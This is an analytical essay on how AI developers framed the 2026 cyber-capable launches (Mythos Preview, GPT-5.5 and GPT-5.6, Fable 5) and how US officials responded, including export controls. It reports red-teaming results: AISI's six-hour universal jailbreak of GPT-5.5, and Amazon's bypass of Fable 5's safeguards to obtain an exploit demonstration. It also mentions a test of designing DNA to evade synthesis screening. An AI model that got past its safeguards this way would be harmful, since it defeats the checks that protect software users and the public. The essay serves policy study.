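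It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But these organisations had also started spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that earlier AI tools had already searched.

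A comparison of the launches therefore can't hold capability constant. Someone who relied on AISI's figures at the start of May would have thought the models equally capable, but officials who had been talking to Anthropic since before the launch may already have known about the stronger version.

### How Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) combined a defensive programme with the alarming claim that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans". Anthropic said its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected less careful developers to have similar models soon, and warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

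Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, in which eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it did not plan to release the model generally and needed better safeguards before customers could use models of this kind at scale.

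This launch combined the offensive and defensive framings. In Entman's terms, Anthropic defined the problem as attack and the remedy as defence, and each depended on the other. The danger was the reason to withhold the model, and the programme let the company do something with the model besides warn about it.

Anthropic's technical post was more balanced than the launch page. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "a watershed moment for security". In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote two in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Carlini and colleagues still expected defenders to gain more in the long run, though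 attackers might gain more at first if developers were careless about release.

The launch page featured a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services depend on. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. Carlini and colleagues explained that the flaw was not critical and would probably be hard to turn into a working attack. Both descriptions are accurate, but an official with little time was more likely to see the launch page.

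Much of the claim was also difficult to check in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic therefore kept the details secret. For some flaws it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would later let it prove it had already found them. Outside specialists reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. That supports the ratings, but it doesn't show whether another model could have found the same flaws.

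### How OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5

OpenAI emphasised GPT-5.5's safeguards and usefulness. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was releasing the model with its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The safeguards were supposed to make misuse harder without getting in the way of legitimate work. Subscribers to four paid plans received the model straight away.

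The system card contained the more worrying results. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" in cybersecurity but below "Critical", the level at which a model can attack many well-protected, real-world systems through unknown flaws without human help. In one test, GPT-5.5 searched for flaws for several days and produced credible leads in heavily protected software, including web browsers, but it did not turn any of them into a complete attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence for the High rating and against a Critical one.

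Outside testers compared GPT-5.5 with different baselines, so their findings do not really conflict. Irregular, a security company, judged that on some practical tasks the model gave novices and moderately skilled hackers significant uplift over what they could do without it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had its specialists try similar tasks and found the model only marginally more capable than an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI could have used Irregular's finding to write an alarming announcement or CAISI's to write a reassuring one.

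On 7 May OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for vetted security workers. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) used the phrase "democratizing AI-powered defense" and described three levels of access. The ordinary model refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw. A vetted user can get GPT-5.5 to write the exploit, and a smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber to run it against a live target. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

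The word "defence" in OpenAI's post described the customer more than the output. An approved tester and a criminal could receive the same exploit, and the company relied on identity checks, monitoring and limits on permitted targets to keep it from the criminal. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it chose its partners, but applied it to access to the whole model, whereas OpenAI applied it to certain requests.

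OpenAI's approach therefore depended heavily on whether its safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, which got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from confirming that the final version worked. The company's phrase "strongest set of safeguards to date" could still be true, since it compared them only with OpenAI's earlier ones.

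The AI Security Institute (AISI) described the two models in much the same way. Its post on Mythos Preview called the model "a step up" and mentioned its defensive uses near the end. *Updates on AISI's work* describes GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models the institute had tested and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks. British officials who read only their own institute's posts would have noticed little difference in framing.

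### What officials did between April and July

Officials took several kinds of action over the following three months, but most of them did not single out either of the spring models.

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | Model affected |
|---|---|---|
| By 7 April | US officials discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with Anthropic | Mythos Preview |
| April | AISI published its results with advice to install updates, control access and keep logs | Mythos Preview |
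| April | CAISI and AISI tested the model before its launch | GPT-5.5 |
| Late May | The White House postponed an executive order on advanced models | Future models |
| 2 June | President Trump signed a slightly different version | Future models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| By 25 June | Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next launch | GPT-5.6 |
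| 26 June | OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies | GPT-5.6 |
| By 8 July | The administration lifted the limits, and OpenAI scheduled a general release for 9 July | GPT-5.6 |

The contrast in April was mainly between the companies' decisions. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the June request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. If so, officials asked neither company to restrict its model in April. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview by choice, not in response to policy.

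Mythos Preview does seem to have started more conversations in government. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic said the project had prompted wide discussion with governments. After several weeks of work with partners and US officials, the company was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. The project's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but it probably did work with officials as it said.

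### The executive order

Trump signed the order the same day. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) records it as Executive Order 14409. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. They would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models.

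Under that framework, a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, who get it early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting AI executives to a signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). That draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the consultations.

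*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House order, contains both of the responses that theories of the policy process would predict. Classified tests and early government access would be expected after an offensive report, while early access for infrastructure companies resembles a response to a defensive report. The order's opening is also two-sided, stating that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but raises new national security considerations, and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

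A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) was more alarming. It warned that advanced models could find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human involvement. The warning resembles both Anthropic's launch page and AISI's account of its tests, so the similarity doesn't show where the committee got the idea.

Project Glasswing may have influenced the order's design more than its language. By June it offered officials a working scheme that gave trusted defenders a powerful model first, the kind of ready-made solution Kingdon described. But OpenAI also had a trusted-access scheme. The order's figure of 30 days looks like a compromise between the 90 in the draft and the 14 that some in the industry wanted.

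### The limits on GPT-5.6

Three weeks after the order, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The agencies had not yet finished the framework. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June.

Accounts of the government's role differed. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had "approved" the roughly 20 companies that received the preview. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that their participation had been "shared with the government", which sounds more like notification than approval. When the limits ended, a White House official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that there had been no "green light" because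 OpenAI did not need one. Yet Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, repeated the report that the White House had cleared the launch. Either way, OpenAI delayed a general release for about two weeks at the government's request, and Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

The episode counts against the idea that framing explains the government's behaviour. OpenAI had spent the spring presenting its models as tools for defenders and had cooperated with officials early, but it still faced limits. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards on any model that powerful.

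### How much could wording explain?

The difference between the responses to the two spring launches can be split into two parts. Let M stand for the circumstances of Anthropic's launch and G for those of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's launch counts as offensive framing, which is already a simplification, then

P(offensive, M) − P(defensive, G) = [P(offensive, M) − P(defensive, M)] + [P(defensive, M) − P(defensive, G)]

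The bracket with M in both terms is the effect of wording. The other bracket is the effect of everything else that differed between the launches, and that effect could be large.

Mythos Preview came first, so by the time OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, officials had known for at least two weeks that a model could do this kind of work. A second such model was less surprising, and OpenAI's announcement would probably have attracted less attention even if it had copied Anthropic's word for word.

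Access also differed. When only chosen organisations can use a model, other companies and governments want to join them, and officials have time to negotiate over who should. Officials had less to negotiate over once OpenAI's subscribers were already using GPT-5.5. A company that withholds a model also gives up revenue, which may persuade people more than the words it uses to describe the model, although The Decoder raised the possibility that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a wide release.

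Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US government. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense had labelled the company a supply chain security risk. The day after the Mythos announcement, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that a federal court in California had put the label on hold and that the administration had not yet commented on Project Glasswing. The dispute may have led some officials to distrust Anthropic and dismiss its warning as self-promotion, and others to want tighter control over its most powerful model. Either group might have reacted differently to the same words from OpenAI.

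GPT-5.6 offers some evidence on these other circumstances. OpenAI's general approach to defenders had changed little since April, but the government's response had changed, so something besides wording can lead to limits on a model. Capability is the obvious candidate, and Axios's source gave it as the reason. But GPT-5.5 had already scored level with Mythos Preview on AISI's tests. If "Mythos-like" scores on those tests were enough, officials should have asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.5 too.

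Perhaps officials relied on harder tests, such as those that later showed a difference between the models, or on classified ones. The politics had also changed between April and late June. Trump had signed the order and the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic, so letting OpenAI launch without restrictions might have looked like favouritism. The claim about capability came from one anonymous person, who said in the same conversation that the administration was not becoming more heavy-handed.

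The comparison still supports a few modest conclusions. Similar published scores did not lead to similar treatment, so officials were not relying on AISI's results alone. Defensive language did not prevent limits on OpenAI's next model. Anthropic's launch may also have affected later decisions by giving officials a standard of comparison. Axios's source described GPT-5.6 by its resemblance to Anthropic's model, which most people knew from the company's warning about it, rather than by its score or any formal threshold.

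That influence would be hard to separate from that of the model itself, because "Mythos-like" could refer to the warning, to the thousands of flaws or to both. The classified tests that the order requires could help. If officials set a threshold in advance and apply it to every developer, a launch announcement should matter less to whether a model faces a review. People inside government could then check whether two models on the same side of the threshold still got different treatment, but outsiders would have to rely on their account.

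## One finding described as a threat and as routine defence

The spring launches involved two different models, but in June 2026 American officials and security specialists described the same finding in opposite ways. Researchers at Amazon had got Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, to find and fix flaws in code they supplied, despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how a flaw could be exploited. Officials saw this as a way to access a cyberweapon and placed the model under export controls, while Anthropic and many security specialists saw it as the ordinary work of keeping software safe.

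### From launch to recall and back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had strong safeguards so that the public could use it, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
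| 9 June | Anthropic launched both models | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign user | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | The department exempted a list of approved organisations | Nobody | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls | The public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

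Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding on 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. The next day, officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official who said they had begged the company for hours to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said officials had simply set a 90-minute deadline and given no details of the threat.

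Anthropic had not withdrawn Fable when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Officials seem to have wanted this result. When Amodei told Lutnick the order meant the model could not stay available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

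### The administration's case

Lutnick's letter contained little about the finding itself. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

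Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The letter therefore shows that officials regarded the models as dangerous, but not how they understood Amazon's report. Evidence of their reasoning has to come from public statements and anonymous interviews.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest account under his own name on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic had called the bypass minor, but Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate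 a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. He presented this second-hand account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

Officials gave Axios further reasons. One said they did not see other models as national security threats because none passed the bar Mythos had set (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Another said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Several complained about Anthropic's attitude. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

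The most alarming version appears in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If true, this would make the export control order much easier to defend, but the people who have publicly discussed Amazon's report describe a far smaller finding.

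The administration's case does not depend entirely on that claim. Anthropic had released Fable on the understanding that its safeguards would hold, and someone got past part of them within two days. Mowshowitz, who rejects the argument in this instance, compares it to a bear that escapes from its cage and eats two flowers, where the escape matters more than the flowers. Officials also said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings, which they felt gave them "proof", but they did not publish the agency's assessment.

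### The case for routine defence

Anthropic replied on the night of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described the finding as a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass and that defenders used this level of ability every day. It supported giving the government a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but said this order met none of those conditions.

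On 30 June the company published its own comparison. It had asked eight other models to produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, and all eight could, so the demonstration gave an attacker almost no additional capability. The eight were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and five older or smaller Claude models.

This is good evidence about the demonstration, even though Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests itself. It is weaker evidence about the bypass, because a task that every model can do is too easy to show what the strongest model could have done with the same technique.

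Anthropic had also been selective at first. Its 12 June statement mentioned the discovery of minor flaws but not the exploit demonstration, which it described only on 30 June. The company wrote the statement within hours of the order, so the omission may have been due to haste, but it made the finding sound more purely defensive than it was.

The first outside support came from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had helped renegotiate the 2013 controls on intrusion software. Anthropic had sent her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion, and she appears to have been the only independent expert to read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had got the model to do what defenders most need from it, which is to find flaws, repair them and check that the repairs work. She argued that removing this ability would make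 the model worse at defence, and that foreign and downloadable models would offer it anyway.

Moussouris's review calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her and she runs a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. But she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and had little to gain from annoying the department. Mowshowitz noted a few days later that he had seen nobody accuse her of lying or misreading the paper.

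More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter by 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said they relied on such models to secure code, and questioned whether the reported behaviour counted as offensive. Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter is useful evidence of defenders' needs but not of Amazon's findings.

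The letter combined two arguments with different implications. The signatories argued that defenders need the ability, which is a reason to make it widely available. They also argued that many models already have it. That is a reason to think controlling one of them is pointless, but it is hardly reassuring. They wrote that AI had been producing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year", which an official could quote to support controlling every such model.

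### Where the descriptions parted

Some of the disagreement may have been about the same code. Anthropic wrote that Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris wrote about scripts for testing repairs. If they meant the same output, both descriptions could be accurate, because checking a repair often means trying to trigger the original flaw. Whether the code is a test or an attack depends on whose software someone runs it against.

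Officials compared Fable's behaviour with what Anthropic had promised, and found that the safeguards had let through something they were supposed to stop. Anthropic compared the same behaviour with that of other products on the market and found nothing new. Both findings can be true, because a safeguard can fail without giving anyone uplift.

Anthropic's own rules make the finding harder to label. Fable's safeguards had originally blocked the behaviour, which is why Amazon needed a bypass. Anthropic said it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and that Amazon had only got into this margin. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic classed repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, but listed writing exploits among the high-risk activities that Fable should refuse. Amazon's researchers had got the model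 to do some of both. "Routine defence" therefore describes most of the finding, but not the exploit demonstration, even if other models could do the same easily.

Mowshowitz suggested a test that would have dealt with the administration's main worry. Testers would choose real software with a flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. One group would work on it using Fable with the bypass, and another using models such as GPT-5.5. If the Fable group did no better, the bypass had not released the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic said that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

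Members of Congress asked for similar evidence. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick asking whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the testing centre elsewhere in the department (S&P Global, 2026).

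According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Amazon had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. But the tests may have taken place after the order, in which case they are not evidence of what officials believed on 12 June.

### What changed the outcome

Anthropic's staff made the comparison with other models by telephone on 12 June, before Lutnick's letter arrived, but it did not persuade officials or prevent the order. The fuller tests may have had more influence, since the company spent the next two weeks going through the evidence with the government, and officials find a result they have watched people produce more persuasive than a chief executive's assurance during a crisis.

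The defenders' description did not bring a quick reversal either. Moussouris's review and the open letter were both public by 15 June, but talks had reached an impasse by the next day, according to Herrera and Nolan, and Fable stayed offline for two more weeks. Officials may have discounted the description because of who gave it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration regarded the expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat".

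Officials did not start describing the models as mainly defensive either. On the day the department lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

In the partial release of 26 June, Mythos came back before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards. This order suggests that officials were worried more about who could use the model than about what it could do. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners". Officials still treated the capability as a threat, but they chose trusted access, which one would expect after a report framed as defensive.

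Fable returned only after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic did this "working closely with the government", so the filter was probably a condition of the release, or at least made it easier to approve. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) cites a company source who said that the flaws that worried the government had already been known and patched. If so, the filter mattered more as a sign of cooperation than as protection for the affected software.

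In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick gave more weight to Anthropic's promises. The company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. In its announcement, Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power.

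Both sides had other reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that investors would not like a company whose products the government might switch off at any time. The government's legal position was uncertain. Mayer Brown found that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that accessing software remotely, without transferring the underlying technology, was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on 23 June. The official who had spoken of strengthening the government's own security within a few weeks may also have been right about how long it would take.

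The commitments and the filter are the best-supported explanations for the lifting of the controls. Lutnick cited the commitments as grounds for the decision, and the filter was ready when Fable returned. The expert criticism probably made the controls politically harder to keep, but no official is on record as accepting that Amazon had found only routine defensive work. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted at the time that it was unclear which changes or assurances had led to the decision.

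Amazon's finding may not have been the main cause of the order. The *Washington Post*, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. According to Axios, the administration had already threatened Anthropic with such controls after learning that a foreign company it linked to China had access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a similar suspicion partly motivated the order, although Anthropic said that officials never raised it when they discussed the bypass.

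On this account, the controls were a ready-made solution of the kind Kingdon described, and Amazon's report was the occasion for using them. If so, a calmer description of the report might have delayed the order but not prevented it.

### The cost to defenders

Anthropic says the new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but admits that the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

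In an example with invented numbers, Fable receives a million coding requests, of which 100 are malicious. The old filter stops 50 of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The new filter stops 99 and wrongly flags 2%, which means about 10,000 more harmless requests are flagged.

| | Malicious requests stopped | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 50 | 9,999 |
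| New filter | 99 | 19,998 |
| Change | 49 more | 9,999 more |

The new filter would flag about 200 more harmless requests for each additional malicious one it stopped. That could be worthwhile if each malicious request might lead to a serious attack. But if the person can get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, as Anthropic's tests suggest for Amazon's example, blocking the request on Fable achieves very little.

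Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She said most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they are left with a model that routes some of their work to a weaker one. She expected other American developers to adopt oversensitive filters too, to avoid similar treatment.

Her earlier prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass looks wrong if the 99% figure is accurate. Her warning that a fix would obstruct defenders was right, at least by Anthropic's own description of the filter. Defenders regained access to the model, but the government secured a block on behaviour that Anthropic had described as routine defensive work.

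### Did Anthropic invite the order?

Some critics thought the company had brought the order on itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who attributed the order to Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and added, "One reaps what one sows." The security researcher Peter Girnus also blamed Anthropic's publicity, writing that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it (Kahn, 2026, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

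There is some evidence for this. Two days before the order, Amodei published an essay that used Mythos as the main example of the dangers of advanced AI and called for mandatory testing. Politico reported that White House officials had heard Amodei compare the technology to a nuclear bomb and were baffled when he declined to take Fable offline. Sacks also used the company's warnings against it. These officials may have been looking for an argument that would embarrass Anthropic, but the one they used was based on the company's own statements.

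One reply is that a developer has to report a dangerous capability if it is real, and the British tests and later exploit benchmarks suggest that this one was. Keeping quiet would have left software maintainers and officials with less time to prepare, without making Mythos any less capable. If governments restrict only the companies that disclose such results, developers will learn to disclose less.

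LeCun's charge and this reply are partly about different things. Anthropic's warnings could have made the order more likely even if they were all accurate, and a true warning can still be worth giving when it does some harm. The company also had some choice about how to give its warnings. Officials can learn more about what a model can do from the number of exploits it wrote than from a comparison to a nuclear bomb, which mostly conveys how worried they should be.

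Anthropic had also warned that the underlying model, Mythos, was dangerous, but said that safeguards reduced the risk of the public version, Fable, to about that of products already on the market. An official who believed the warning had good reason to be alarmed by any gap in the safeguards. Anthropic had said before the order that some narrow bypasses were inevitable, but there was no agreed way to judge which ones were serious. The company began drafting a severity scale with its partners only after the order.

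Softer language might not have spared Anthropic, since OpenAI's did not prevent the limits on GPT-5.6. The administration's advisers also did not always take Anthropic's warnings at face value. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, and eight months later he criticised it for not living up to the same warnings. He could have held Anthropic to its own standard while still thinking that standard exaggerated. If so, the warnings gave him a way to defend the order but had not persuaded him of the danger.

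## How developers and evaluators report dual-use results

The warnings that Sacks used against Anthropic came from the company's own publications. Officials and journalists learn much of what they know about a model from such documents, so what developers measure and how they summarise it matter. Four documents from 2026 give some idea of current practice, though they are too few to count as a survey: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the AI Security Institute's April post on Mythos Preview. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes several of OpenAI's biology tests.

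| Document and subject | What it measures | Main comparison | What outsiders cannot see or use | How the summary words the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, cyber | Mostly attack | Earlier Claude models | The version with fewer safeguards, except for vetted users | "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released" |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, biology | Mostly help with weapons, plus one exercise on protecting crops | Human experts and earlier models | The names of the ten pathogens in one test | It could help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace a rare expert |
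| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, cyber | Attack | GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own danger threshold | Exploit writing, which OpenAI blocked at launch | "a significant step up in cyber capabilities" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2, biology | Danger levels, plus general research skill | Danger thresholds and real experimental results | 21 unpublished results used in one test | "High", one level below "Critical" |
| AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview, cyber | Attack | Earlier models and a human expert's estimated time | The model, which Anthropic had not released | "a step up" |

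The cyber tests focused heavily on attack. Anthropic put its section on secure and defensive coding with the tests of its safeguards rather than the tests of capability. The section therefore probably covers whether the filters let defenders work, not how much the model helps them.

The framing of biology results was more mixed, partly because the companies also sell these models to scientists. Anthropic reported protein design and organic chemistry results in a separate chapter on capabilities, about 180 pages after the weapons tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life scientists, puts a chapter on beneficial capabilities before the risk tests. The order seems to depend on who the company expects to read the document.

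### Summaries and the results behind them

Anthropic's summary of the weapons results is more definite than the main text. In the summary, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the main text, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, that it has treated earlier models as passing it to be cautious, and that the new results suggest Mythos 5.1 "may cross" it. The summary does mention some uncertainty, but an official who read only that page could easily think Anthropic had established that the model passes the threshold, when the judgment is partly a precaution.

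The individual results could lead to very different headlines. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.22. In another test, it had to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA synthesis companies' screening and then assemble into a virus. It met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work.

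Expert ratings also varied. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. With so few raters, a writer who quotes only one can make the model sound dangerous or useless.

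Even tests of protective work can be used as evidence of danger. Anthropic had five teams spend 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Each team had a biologist and an expert in using language models. The biologists were plant-disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the generalists' plans. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

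This is good news for a ministry of agriculture, but Anthropic ran the exercise to test whether generalists with a model could match scarce experts because the same ability would help a team develop a new weapon. Anthropic describes no team that worked without the model, so the exercise cannot show how much the model improved performance.

The company used similar exercises for its next model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the graders' estimate that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the plans without Mythos 5.2. The participants had 16 hours, or two working days, so the result could be reported as a sevenfold time saving. It could also be reported as showing that the model helped people write poor plans faster, since no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

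OpenAI treats some general research skills in the same way. In one test that Turner quotes, GPT-6.2 has to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. OpenAI says it wants to know whether the model could help researchers choose what to test. In another, the model has to propose new methods in computational biology. OpenAI says it runs this test because scientific creativity could be a "gateway to threat-relevant avenues of research", though either reason would fit either test.

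### Why attack tests dominate

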